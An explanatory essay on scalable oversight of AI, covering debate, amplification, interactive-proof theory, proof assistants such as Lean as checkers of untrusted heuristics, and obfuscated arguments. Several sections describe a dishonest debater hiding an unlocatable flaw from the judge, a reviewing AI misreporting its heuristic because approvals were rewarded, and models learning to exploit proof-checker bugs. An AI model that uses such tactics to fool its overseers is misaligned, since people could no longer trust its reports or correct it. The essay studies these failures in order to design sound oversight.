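# Can AI oversight safely rely on heuristic steps that no human can check?

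## Oversight protocols and the steps humans cannot check

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems on work people cannot fully evaluate by themselves. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) defines the problem as whether an overseer with limited resources can evaluate and steer a more capable system, even when the overseer could not reproduce the system's reasoning. Most proposed solutions are oversight protocols, fixed procedures that a limited judge uses to evaluate the work of a more capable AI. Researchers want these protocols mainly for training, because developers shape a model by rewarding some of its outputs over others, and a judge who makes mistakes will reward the wrong ones.

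The obvious procedure is for a person to read the AI's work and judge whether it is good. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the limits of this procedure. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves, such as sorting images. They cannot perform a backflip in a robot's body, but they can recognize a good one. On harder tasks, an answer may have flaws too subtle for a person to notice, even with an explanation. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls some of these tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can take in enough of the situation to judge what an AI is doing in these cases.

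People often lack the patience to check work that they have the skill to check. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2024), in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, take the case of an AI that drafts laws. Robert Moses, an unelected New York official, gained enormous power by writing a few key phrases into state bills, and the legislators who voted for the bills did not notice. Trusting a law drafted by an AI would therefore require knowledgeable lawyers to check all of it, and training the AI would require them to do this for every example. Code reviewers are already under this kind of strain. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. In open-source AI projects, they found that human reviewers' comments per line on AI-assisted changes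 had fallen by June 2026 to 36% of the early 2024 rate. Comments are a rough proxy for attention, and the rate also fell (to 46%) on changes with no detected AI use. But regular contributors' median code output nearly tripled over the same period, and it would be surprising if reviewers had kept up.

### Reducing a large claim to small ones

Amplification and debate both break a question that a person cannot judge into questions that a person can. In Christiano and colleagues' version of amplification, a human expert splits a question into useful subquestions, passes these to copies of the current AI model, and combines the replies into an answer. The model then trains to produce that answer directly. At first it replies at random and the human does all the work. Once it has learned the easy answers, the human can use them to build slightly harder ones for it to learn, and the process repeats.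 If all goes well, the model eventually approximates what an enormous team of copies of the human would have said. The method worked on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, where the model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. However, a hand-written program split up the questions in place of the human, so the experiments did not test whether people can split up real tasks.

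Debate uses an opponent instead. In the zero-sum game that Irving and colleagues propose, two AIs answer the same question and take turns making short statements, after which a human decides which of them said the most true and useful things. Their clearest example is counting primes. Alice states how many primes there are below some huge number and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, Bob chooses again, and eventually they disagree about a single number. The judge does some addition and checks whether that number is prime. For all numbers of up to 100 binary digits, this takes about 100 rounds, while a direct count would mean checking roughly 10³⁰ candidates.

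Beth Barnes, who ran early experiments on debate, explained how it relates to amplification in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. Amplification trains a model to imitate a whole tree of questions and subquestions. In debate, both AIs represent the tree internally and follow one path down it to something a human can check. That path is evidence for the whole tree only if the opponent would have found any false branch. Irving and colleagues therefore base debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as an empirical question. The claim can fail, most seriously with obfuscated arguments, which both sides know to be flawed although neither can locate the flaw with reasonable effort.

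Experimental results for debate are encouraging but modest. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people choose between two statements about little-known technologies, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. By design, about half of the judges started from a mistaken general belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, compared with 50% for random guessing, whereas hearing a single AI adviser produced no gain. Results were mixed when AI models were the judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that may be chance. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with another AI as the judge. Adding a debate opponent closed about 45% of the gap in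 peak accuracy between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the true answers. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

The theory of these protocols uses terms from the study of interactive proofs in computer science. A prover is the powerful, untrusted party that argues for a claim, and a verifier is the limited, trusted party that checks it. Debate has two competing provers. A protocol has soundness if the verifier rarely accepts a false claim, and completeness if an honest prover can get true claims accepted. It needs both, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound but useless. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) prove separate soundness and completeness results in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*.

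An oracle is a black box that answers questions. Brown-Cohen and Irving use one to model human judgement. In their example, a researcher asks an AI to review the literature on caffeine and learning and to leave out any study with "clear methodological flaws". There is no formula for what counts as clear, so each study requires a query to the oracle. In their simplest protocol, one AI writes out the entire review and predicts at each such step what a human expert would say. Its opponent points to one step as wrong, and the human judges only that step, so a review with thousands of judgement calls needs only one human answer.

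Real judges are less reliable than the oracles assumed in theorems, so *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) states its guarantees in terms of two error rates: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the human makes a mistake in carrying it out. The second rate matters more than one might expect. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) constructed learning problems in which each wrong verdict can lead the AI to give k wrong answers, where k can be any constant.

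### Knowledge that comes without an argument

All of this assumes that the path down the tree ends in something a human can judge. Barnes and Christiano (2020) give a reason to doubt this in *Debate update*. They work from the hypothesis that there are broadly two ways to know things. One is step-by-step reasoning, as in logic or computation. The other is generalising from data, as when an experienced physicist senses which way of setting up a problem will turn messy. Debate is built to verify the first. In a later discussion of the work, Barnes wrote that debate probably does not work very well for knowledge that comes from finding patterns in data.

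An expert's reasons may not resemble any argument a layperson could follow. Barnes and Christiano suggest that experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can, in reasonable time, write an argument for that confidence that a layperson could verify step by step. Experts think in concepts that laypeople lack, and may trust those concepts because they have worked before, without being able to derive them from anything simpler.

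Here, a heuristic is a learned rule or intuition that gives answers without a proof or an explicit argument. A heuristic step is an intermediate claim in an argument that is supported only by a heuristic's output, so there is no proof or reasoning behind it to check. Mathematicians who work with proof assistants, programs that check formal proofs, also use heuristics, but only to find a proof, which the program then checks.

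Spelling out a heuristic in steps small enough for a human to check can make an argument too long to use. Brown-Cohen and Irving accept that this can always be done in principle, because every heuristic is a computation. On a standard assumption about computers, the spelled-out version is longer only by a polynomial factor, but that can still be far too long. If the length grew as the cube, 10,000 steps for the AI would become a trillion for the human. They also consider the case in which the human version is about as long as the AI's entire training data, because training has condensed all that experience into a quick rule. No debater could write out an argument of that length.

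Lechner and colleagues think most of an advanced AI's advantage over people probably lies in what it has learned, rather than in raw computation. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The general problem appears to be intractable in the worst case, so AlphaFold has presumably learned something about the proteins that occur in nature. This is a plausible argument rather than a measurement, but if it holds, a protocol that refuses all heuristic steps loses much of what makes the AI worth consulting. The same issue arises in amplification. Christiano and colleagues expected that a model trained on decomposed answers might learn heuristics that treat the problem as a whole, and they considered this flexibility important because solving the pieces separately can be much less efficient.

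Heuristic steps can be hard to check for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. Some would take too much work to check in full. A lawyer could examine any given clause of a machine-drafted law, but not every clause of every draft. For these steps, an overseer can obtain the correct answer in a few cases and learn something about the rest.

Other steps are beyond human competence to check today, but later events will show whether they were right. Nobody can tell whether an economic forecast is right by inspecting it, but in a few years it can be compared with the actual figures. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) observe in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that science has mostly corrected its bad judgements in this way; nineteenth-century physicists believed in a luminiferous aether until experiment and a better theory led them to abandon it. An overseer can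 check steps against outcomes only if waiting is safe, and it may not be. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, describes some tasks as "unsafe to verify". An assurance that a powerful AI is harmless is the plainest case, because finding out that it was wrong would require releasing the AI.

For a third group there will never be ground truth, meaning a correct answer obtained independently of the heuristic under test. Suppose an AI must decide how much weight to give a safety test on a small model as evidence about a much larger one. Bowkis and colleagues class such decisions as tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The larger model's later behaviour would not show whether the AI had weighed the evidence sensibly, since the outcome could be good or bad either way.

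### A software review with 1,000 judgements

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate debate with a pull request, a proposed change to a shared body of code. One AI writes the change and the other attacks it. The attacker claims that a function returns a wrong value, and the author responds by tracing through the function. The attacker then disputes one call to a software library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the attacker replies that the live system runs a different version. A human can settle the debate by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

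In a harder case, a change lets a web service accept a new type of uploaded file, and a reviewing AI declares the change safe on the basis of 1,000 intermediate judgements. Some of these can be reduced to a checkable fact, such as a version number, but many are pattern recognition. For example, the AI claims that an input cannot reach a function that deletes customer records, because the code resembles code it has learned from in which the input had no such route. If an opponent disputes this claim, the AI may be unable to break it into smaller claims.

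An engineer could trace the possible routes by hand, but at half an hour for each judgement, the full review would take 500 hours, or about three months of work. Another judgement in the same review, whether the service will cope with the holiday traffic, can be checked after the holidays. No event can settle whether the remaining risk is worth taking for the feature, because neither a break-in nor a year without one would prove whether the decision was reasonable.

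Whether the overseer can accept the claim about the delete function depends on three questions. The first is whether the AI applied the heuristic as claimed. The AI might have written "cannot reach" because training rewarded approvals, even though its learned sense of the code indicated the opposite. The AI's use of the heuristic is faithful if the heuristic gave the answer that the argument attributes to it. The overseer can in principle test this by running the heuristic again, without knowing whether the claim about the code is true.

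The heuristic may be wrong even if it was applied faithfully, for example because the service uses a framework that was rare in the training data. Running the heuristic again would only repeat the mistake, so the overseer needs ground truth, or some substitute for it, to check whether the heuristic is right.

An error does not always change the conclusion. A mistake about whether the input can reach the delete function may be harmless if the function demands an administrator's password before it does anything, but it invalidates the whole review if there is no other safeguard. Barnes and Christiano concluded from their experiments that one can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it contains many. A review in which each of 1,000 judgements has to hold is not robust, and it is too large for an overseer who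 can check only a handful of them.

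## How theorem provers use heuristics without trusting them

In a formal proof, as in that software review, the conclusion may be false if one step out of thousands is wrong. Learned heuristics now choose most of the steps in many formal proofs. Mathematicians accept these proofs without knowing how reliable the heuristics are, because a simple program checks every step.

### Proposing steps and rechecking them

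A proof assistant keeps a list of goals, the statements that still need a proof. Users work on them with tactics, commands such as "use induction on n" or "simplify both sides". Suppose the goal is to show that the first n odd numbers add up to n². Induction replaces it with two easier goals, the case n = 0 and the step from n to n + 1. Once no goals remain, the assistant has a complete proof made up of individual applications of logical rules.

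The hard part is choosing tactics, since there may be thousands of options at each point and most do not lead to a proof. A learned model can read the current goals and propose a few tactics, or a lemma (an intermediate statement that might help). The proof assistant runs each proposal, which either fails or produces new goals, and a search program continues from the goals that look most promising. When the search finds a full proof, the kernel, a small trusted program, checks every inference in it.

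A bad heuristic makes the search slower and may make it fail. A tactic that does not apply produces an error message, and a false lemma stays on the list of goals because it has no proof. Neither can turn a false statement into a theorem. In the language of interactive proofs, completeness depends on the heuristic but soundness does not, even if the model proposing the steps is trying to deceive the user.

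### How small the trusted part can be

Robin Milner and colleagues designed the proof assistant Edinburgh LCF around this idea in the 1970s. LCF had a data type for theorems, and its programming language let only a short list of functions create values of that type. Each function corresponded to a rule or axiom of the logic. For example, one takes the theorem "A implies B" and the theorem "A" and returns the theorem "B". Users can write tactics as complicated as they like, but a tactic can obtain a theorem only by calling these functions. The kernel of HOL Light, a later system of the same kind, has roughly 400 lines of code.

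The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn took a somewhat different approach in his Automath project, begun in the late 1960s, which wrote out the full proof so that others could check it with their own programs. A proof assistant meets what logicians now call the de Bruijn criterion if its proofs can be checked by an independent program simple enough for a sceptic to write. This matters for oversight because a verifier who has the proof does not need to trust the prover's computer. Lean, the proof assistant behind most of the recent AI results, works this way. Its chief architect, de Moura, lists a small trusted kernel and independently checkable proofs among its main features in *Lean* (2026).

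Isabelle, a proof assistant in the LCF tradition, uses whole theorem provers as untrusted heuristics. Its tool Sledgehammer takes the user's current goal, selects hundreds of possibly relevant facts from Isabelle's library (partly by machine learning from earlier proofs), and translates the goal and facts into a simpler logic. It then passes the problem to outside provers such as E, Vampire and Z3. If one of them finds a proof, Sledgehammer extracts the facts it used, often only a handful. One of Isabelle's own tactics then searches for a new proof from those facts, and Isabelle's kernel checks that proof. Early versions of Sledgehammer left type information out of the translation to make the outside provers faster, although the developers knew this made the translation unsound. Some of the resulting proofs were nonsense, and Isabelle failed to rebuild them.

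SAT solvers decide whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of constraints, and they produce a certificate for the answer. If a solver finds such an assignment, anyone can check it by plugging it in. If it reports that none exists, there are usually far too many assignments to try, so the solver also writes out a list of further constraints that lead step by step to a contradiction. A small program checks each new constraint by assuming it is false and following the forced consequences until it reaches a contradiction.

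Suppose the constraints are "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b". The certificate first adds the constraint "a". If a were false, the first constraint would make b true and the second would make it false, so a has to be true. The third constraint then makes b true and the fourth makes it false, so no assignment works. The checker can verify these steps without any information about why the solver started with a.

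Such certificates can be enormous. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek studied whether one can color the whole numbers red and blue so that no solution of a² + b² = c² has all three numbers in one color. They showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 and impossible for those up to 7,825. The proof of impossibility was about 200 terabytes, which is too long for any person to read, but a program could check it.

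### From AlphaProof to the results of October 2026

Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof to find proofs heuristically, using Lean's kernel to check them. A language model first translated mathematical problems into Lean, producing 80 million formal statements, according to Nature Asia's (2025) summary of the method, which Nature published on November 12, 2025. AlphaProof then learned to find proofs by reinforcement learning, repeating what had earned a reward. It earned a reward only for proofs that Lean accepted, so a persuasive but wrong argument earned nothing. Translation mistakes did limited harm at this stage, because a mistranslated problem still gave AlphaProof a definite statement to practice on.

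Google DeepMind (2024) announced AlphaProof when the system and a geometry program together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a score equivalent to a silver medal. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the programs took up to three days on some of them.

AI has since moved from competition problems to famous open ones. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 major open problems, by the count in Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*. The model had solved under 10% of the problems it attempted. That failure rate means most attempts were wasted, but it is no reason to doubt a proof that Lean's kernel has checked. However, OpenAI had Lean versions of only some of the proofs. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, quotes a warning from the release that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

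OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presented three further results on October 26. OpenAI had Lean proofs for the two in mathematics and computer science, according to Yang (2026) on the Chinese site DoNews, while experts were reviewing the third, on the physics of quantum chromodynamics. The mathematical result is a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The model found the proof on October 18, and OpenAI had a Lean version the next day. The computer science result refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT, a problem in which each constraint involves three variables, needs time that grows at least as fast as 2^(cn), where n is the number of variables and c is some fixed positive number. The new algorithm's running time grows more slowly, roughly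 as 2 to the power n·log log n/√(log n), up to a constant factor in the exponent. An internal Claude model independently found another such algorithm, which Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents with a Lean formalization.

### What people still have to check

A kernel certifies that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement is the one people had in mind. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, asks whether a Lean-verified proof is sure to be valid. The main worry there is a wrongly encoded theorem rather than bugs in Lean.

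Formalization reduces how much a reader must check by hand. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release that includes a file listing its twelve main formal statements, so a reader checking the translation can read those instead of 249 pages. The reader must also check the definitions each statement relies on, and some of Lean's conventions are surprising. Subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. Someone who forgets this can write a formula that looks like the intended one but means something else.

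The error can also be in the original problem statement. In late 2025 Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, on problem 124 in a catalog of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Aristotle found a Lean proof within hours. Erdős had stated the problem in three papers, but in two of them he left out a key condition, without which the problem follows from a known result. Aristotle had correctly proved this easier version, but the question that Erdős presumably meant remained open.

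OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, raised a similar dispute. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) report in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* that OpenAI fully formalized the solution in Lean. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems to qualify for the problem's million-dollar prize only through a controversial loophole. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean formalization does not correspond to the natural-language proof. If so, the formal theorem still stands, but the kernel never checked the argument in the manuscript.

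Sometimes the formal statement is right but covers less than the paper. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) note in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the Lean proof against the Exponential Time Hypothesis gives a slightly weaker bound on the running time than the manuscript. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider checked the formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result for that weaker bound, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Szeider also calculated that the algorithm behind the manuscript's main bound amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, so the theorem does not make practical software faster. The gap is wider in OpenAI's December 2026 work on four-dimensional spheres. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean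 accepted one counterexample to the smooth Poincaré conjecture, while the manuscripts claim infinitely many.

In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), Wu and colleagues found that the best model of the time translated 25.3% of a set of competition problems perfectly into formal statements. Models have improved greatly since then. People make translation mistakes too, and *ReForm* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports semantic errors in up to 38.5% of formal statements that human experts wrote for existing benchmarks.

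*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) found that the formal and informal versions did not match for more than half of the problems in a widely used benchmark. The best published systems were reportedly 97% accurate at translating and 69% at proving, which would suggest about 67% for the two steps together. But when the researchers counted only proofs of the problem as originally worded, the figure was about 36%. With corrected statements it rose to 70%. These figures come from 2025 and are weak evidence about the translations of late 2026. But an AI that attempts hundreds of open problems will probably still tend to succeed on the ones that somebody wrote down wrongly, because leaving out a condition often makes a hard problem easy.

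Other gaps are easier to find. A Lean file can add an axiom, and if the axiom is the desired theorem or something equally strong, the proof is worthless. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, so a reader can catch this in seconds. The command native_decide adds an axiom less obviously. When a calculation can settle a statement, the kernel can do the calculation itself, but slowly. With native_decide, Lean compiles the calculation into machine code, runs it, and accepts the result as an axiom. The user then has to trust the whole compiler and any faster substitutes programmers have supplied for Lean's functions. One substitute that disagrees with the function it replaces can be enough to prove a contradiction.

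Kernels have bugs too. *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau et al., 2020) reports an average of one critical bug a year in Coq, another major proof assistant. Mathematicians rarely run into such bugs by accident and have no reason to look for them. The risk is higher in reinforcement learning, because a model that stumbles on a bug is rewarded for using it and will learn to use it again. A second, independently written kernel gives good protection, since a false proof would have to get past both. The release that noze describes had been through such a check.

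### Grading proofs without a kernel

Most mathematical arguments are still written in ordinary language, and developers increasingly have AI models grade them. A learned grader is a heuristic, so its errors affect correctness and not just speed. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov and colleagues had AI models grade solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and the models gave some scores up to 20 times as high as expert graders did.

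Training can make models better at checking proofs. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained a verifier to list the flaws in a proof and then score it. A verifier can get the score right while inventing the flaws, so they trained another model to check whether the flaws were real. A proof generator trained against this verifier, with a large amount of computation, scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. That is an excellent result, but competition problems have known solutions and experienced human graders who can correct the verifier.

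Open problems are a harder test. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes running a Google DeepMind system on 700 Erdős problems listed as open, with an AI verifier screening the answers. Human experts graded 200 of the answers that passed and judged 137 fundamentally flawed. The other 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of those answered the question Erdős had meant. The system dates from around the start of 2026, and newer ones would surely do better. Still, when nearly every candidate is wrong, even a fairly accurate grader will pass more bad proofs than good ones. A kernel would have rejected the flawed proofs, but it would also have accepted the 50 correct answers to the wrong question.

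### Accepting evidence short of proof

Mathematicians and cryptographers do rely on one kind of evidence that can be wrong. Encryption software needs large prime numbers, and it usually finds them with the Miller–Rabin test. To test an odd number n, the software writes n − 1 as 2^s·d with d odd, picks a random base a between 2 and n − 2, and computes a^d modulo n (the remainder when a^d is divided by n). The number passes if the result is 1 or n − 1, or if squaring the result modulo n up to s − 1 times gives n − 1. Every prime passes for every base.

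The number 561 shows how a composite can fail the test. Since 560 = 2⁴·35, the calculation with base 2 starts from 2³⁵, which leaves remainder 263 modulo 561. Repeated squaring then gives 166, 67 and 1. So 67² leaves remainder 1, although 67 is neither 1 nor −1 modulo 561. This cannot happen modulo a prime, so 561 is composite. The calculation also reveals factors, because 67 − 1 shares the factor 33 with 561 and 67 + 1 shares the factor 17. But most large composites fail because the repeated squaring never leads to 1, which proves that they are composite without revealing a factor. Nobody may be able to find the factors of such a number, even though it is known to be composite, and this gap also causes trouble for debate.

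A composite number can pass for at most a quarter of the bases, so the probability that it passes for 20 independent random bases is at most (1/4)²⁰, or about 10⁻¹². The probability that a number that has passed is composite is different, because it also depends on how common primes are. Among odd numbers of about 1,000 binary digits, roughly one in 350 is prime, so this probability is at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The guarantee also requires the bases to be random. *Prime and Prejudice* (Albrecht and colleagues, 2018) constructed composite numbers that passed as prime in several cryptographic libraries whose bases were fixed or predictable.

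In *The Epistemic Status of Probabilistic Proof* (1997), the philosopher Don Fallis argued that mathematicians have no good epistemic reason to reject probabilistic proofs as a way of establishing theorems. Ordinary proofs can also be wrong. Mathematicians accept very long proofs, even though the chance of an undetected mistake in one is surely higher than one in a trillion. Fallis considered other possible differences and concluded that none justified rejecting every probabilistic proof while accepting every kind of deductive proof that mathematicians accept.

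Kenny Easwaran replied in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009) that Fallis had considered only what individual mathematicians want. An ordinary proof is transferable, meaning that experts can become convinced of the result just by considering the steps. A list of 20 bases for which n passes the test is not transferable. The author may have tried thousands of bases and published the 20 that worked, so readers have to trust that the bases were chosen at random. In a 2011 paper, Fallis accepted that mathematicians have such collective goals, but argued that transferability still does not explain why they reject probabilistic proofs completely.

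Easwaran's objection is sound as a point about published evidence, but it matters less in oversight. A verifier who doubts the prover's bases can choose new ones and rerun the test in a fraction of a second. The verifier still needs the theorem that limits the chance of error to a quarter for each random base, which holds for every odd composite number, including any that an adversary picks. No comparable theorem limits how often a model's learned sense of code or chemistry will be wrong, and running the same model on the same question again is not an independent test.

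Machine-checked AI proofs complicate transferability, because anybody can rerun the kernel but few people will be convinced by reading the steps. Mathematicians have responded by rewriting the proofs. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that after OpenAI released a proof that certain Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist, a result about prime numbers, mathematicians posted one simpler version after another, often with help from AI. One was three pages long. Bryce Kerr, who assembled another, generally asks an AI for the main ideas of an AI paper and then tries to fill in the details, rather than reading the paper directly.

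### Claims with no formal statement

Formalization takes effort, even for facts that nobody doubts. In *Complexity and Lean*, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) give the example of a short calculation made up of simple operations on strings of bits. It runs in a reasonable amount of time, which is too obvious to need mentioning in a written proof, but proving this in Lean is very complicated. AI is quickly reducing the effort required. The post was prompted by results that had not been formalized, and according to an update, OpenAI has since released a Lean proof of one of them.

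Easier formalization would help with some of the 1,000 judgements in the software review. "This input cannot reach the function that deletes customer records" could become a theorem, given a precise model of the programming language, the web framework and the server's configuration. A kernel could check a proof of that theorem, but people would still have to decide whether the model matched the live system. Mathematicians can build on definitions that many others have used and tested, whereas the engineers would have to write much of their model from scratch, and a mistake in it could hide the route that an attacker would use.

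Many of the other judgements are not supported by such a theorem. No axioms settle whether the service will cope with the holiday traffic or whether the remaining risk is worth taking. Some researchers hope to use what they call heuristic arguments to make estimates checkable by machine even where proof is impossible, but for now a kernel has nothing to check in these cases.

The heuristic only helps find a proof. Once Lean has accepted the proof, we could delete the model that found it and have just as much reason to believe the theorem. But if an AI says that a code change is safe because it resembles safe code the AI has learned from, the only evidence is the AI's learned sense of resemblance.

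## Why breaking an argument into smaller steps can fail

Debate can handle claims that no kernel can check, because a person judges the last step. The opponent has to make sure that a mistake in this step would be visible. Theorists have proved that this works when the whole argument could be written out in steps a human can judge. Heuristics often make such an argument far too long, and the obvious way of shortening it lets a dishonest AI hide a mistake.

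### Checking one step of a long argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) analyses the protocol from the caffeine review. Alice writes out T steps, and the judge checks only the one Bob disputes, however large T is. Bob finds that step by doing the same computation and looking for the first place where Alice's version differs. If Alice made no mistake, any step he picks will be correct.

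If solving a problem directly takes T steps, the honest debater does on the order of T log T work, which is only slightly more, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The debate is called "doubly efficient" because the work is manageable for both the honest debater and the judge.

Competition between provers matters here because human judgement is an oracle, which we can query but have no source code for. The most famous theorems about verifying a single powerful prover do not relativise, meaning they fail when the computation can consult an arbitrary oracle. The debate theorem does relativise, so it holds whatever answers the human gives.

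People also disagree, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose Alice leaves a study out of the review and estimates a 3/4 chance that a human would find a clear flaw in the study. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a group of raters, and Alice wins if close to 3/4 of them see the flaw. The number of raters needed depends on how sensitive the final answer is to changes in these probabilities. If shifting every human probability by at most δ always shifts the probability of the final answer by less than Kδ, the judge needs on the order of K² human answers. K can be as large as T, and once it reaches about √T the protocol no longer reduces the number of human answers needed.

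Both versions require a transcript that a careful human could check from beginning to end, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues state as a limitation. If the human-readable argument is as long as the AI's training data, T log T work is useless.

### A model with two oracles

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* extends the theory to this case by adding a second oracle. The first, H, represents human judgement, and the second, D, represents the debaters' learned heuristics. Each answers a question with yes, no or "I don't know". D gives the same answer as H whenever H answers yes or no, and it also answers some questions that H can't. A program that consults only H can reproduce D's answer to a question z of length |z| in about c(|z|) steps, where the function c measures the computation needed to translate from D to H.

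Suppose Alice's own argument takes 1,000 steps, each of which asks D a question, and that each answer takes 1,000 human steps to spell out. A full human-readable transcript would have a million steps. The recursive protocol avoids writing it:

1. Alice writes out the 1,000 steps that rely on D.
2. Bob points to one that he says is wrong.
3. Alice spells out that step in 1,000 human steps.
4. Bob points to one of these, and the human judges it.

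Alice has written 2,000 steps instead of a million. The reduction grows quickly with more layers of heuristics between the AI and the human. Four layers would require about 4,000 steps, compared with a trillion for the full transcript.

The protocol breaks at the second step because Bob may not know which answer to point to. Alice can build her argument from questions to which D's answer is "I don't know", and fill in a definite yes or no for each. If exactly one of those answers is false, neither debater can tell which. Bob would have to go through all 1,000 expansions to find it, which would take the million steps that recursion was supposed to avoid. Bob can object that Alice is making up her answers, but the judge cannot consult D, and a dishonest Bob could make the same objection to an honest argument.

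Another optimistic assumption in the model is that Alice has the resources to translate at least one answer from D into human terms.

### A flaw that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano illustrate obfuscated arguments with prime factors. As a small example, suppose Alice claims that 8,051 is prime. A composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, which here is just under 90, so Alice offers three subclaims: 8,051 has no prime factor from 2 to 30, none from 31 to 60, and none from 61 to 89. Together they would prove her claim. The third is false because 8,051 = 83 × 97, and Bob can discover this in seconds.

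Now replace 8,051 with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. Both debaters can quickly test that it is composite. Alice can still claim that it is prime and divide the possible factors into ranges. Bob knows that exactly one range contains a factor, but if he could reliably say which one, he could keep narrowing the range until he had factored the number. Suppose Alice splits the disputed range 20 times, each time into two parts that are equally likely to contain the factor. If Bob guesses every time, he has about one chance in a million of ending at a false claim. Otherwise the judge finds that the last claim is true, and Alice wins.

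In the prime-counting game that Irving and colleagues proposed, Bob could always choose the half with the wrong count because in the theory he had unlimited computing power.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would fool a judge, because Bob can offer a proof that the primality test is correct. Alice could reply that his proof contains a mistake she cannot locate, but the proof is short enough to check completely. The trick becomes a problem when the honest argument is also long.

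The example also assumes that factoring is hard, which nobody has proved. A proof would settle whether P equals NP, a famous open question in computer science. The evidence that factoring is hard is that decades of work have produced no fast method for ordinary computers, and AI is now testing that evidence. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) reads the statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography is imminent, and the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048. The refutation of the Exponential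 Time Hypothesis in October does not affect the assumption that factoring is hard, since factoring methods much faster than exponential have existed for decades.

So the example still works in December 2026, at least for numbers of this size. If somebody found a fast way to factor, dishonest debaters would need a different search that is too hard for both sides, and there are many candidates.

Breaking an argument into smaller steps can fail even when no cryptography is involved. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debaters who can count something exactly in small ranges but have only a rough heuristic for larger ones. Suppose both happen to know the true total for one very large range, and Alice overstates it by 100. When she has to split the range, she adds about 50 to her estimate for each half, then about 25 for each quarter, and so on. Bob's heuristic is too rough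 to show which half is more wrong. After 20 splits there are about a million small ranges, and if the heuristic is fairly accurate, only about 100 of Alice's counts are wrong. Bob has to guess at every split, so he catches her about once in 10,000 debates.

### The physics debates

Barnes and Christiano came across this problem while running debates between people. In the second half of 2019, their team at OpenAI took questions from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. (It doesn't, apart from a tiny effect of the air.) Two people who understood the physics argued for different answers, one honestly and one dishonestly, and a judge who did not understand it had up to ten minutes to read the debate and choose. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time. For some later debates,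 they accepted only judges who answered five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

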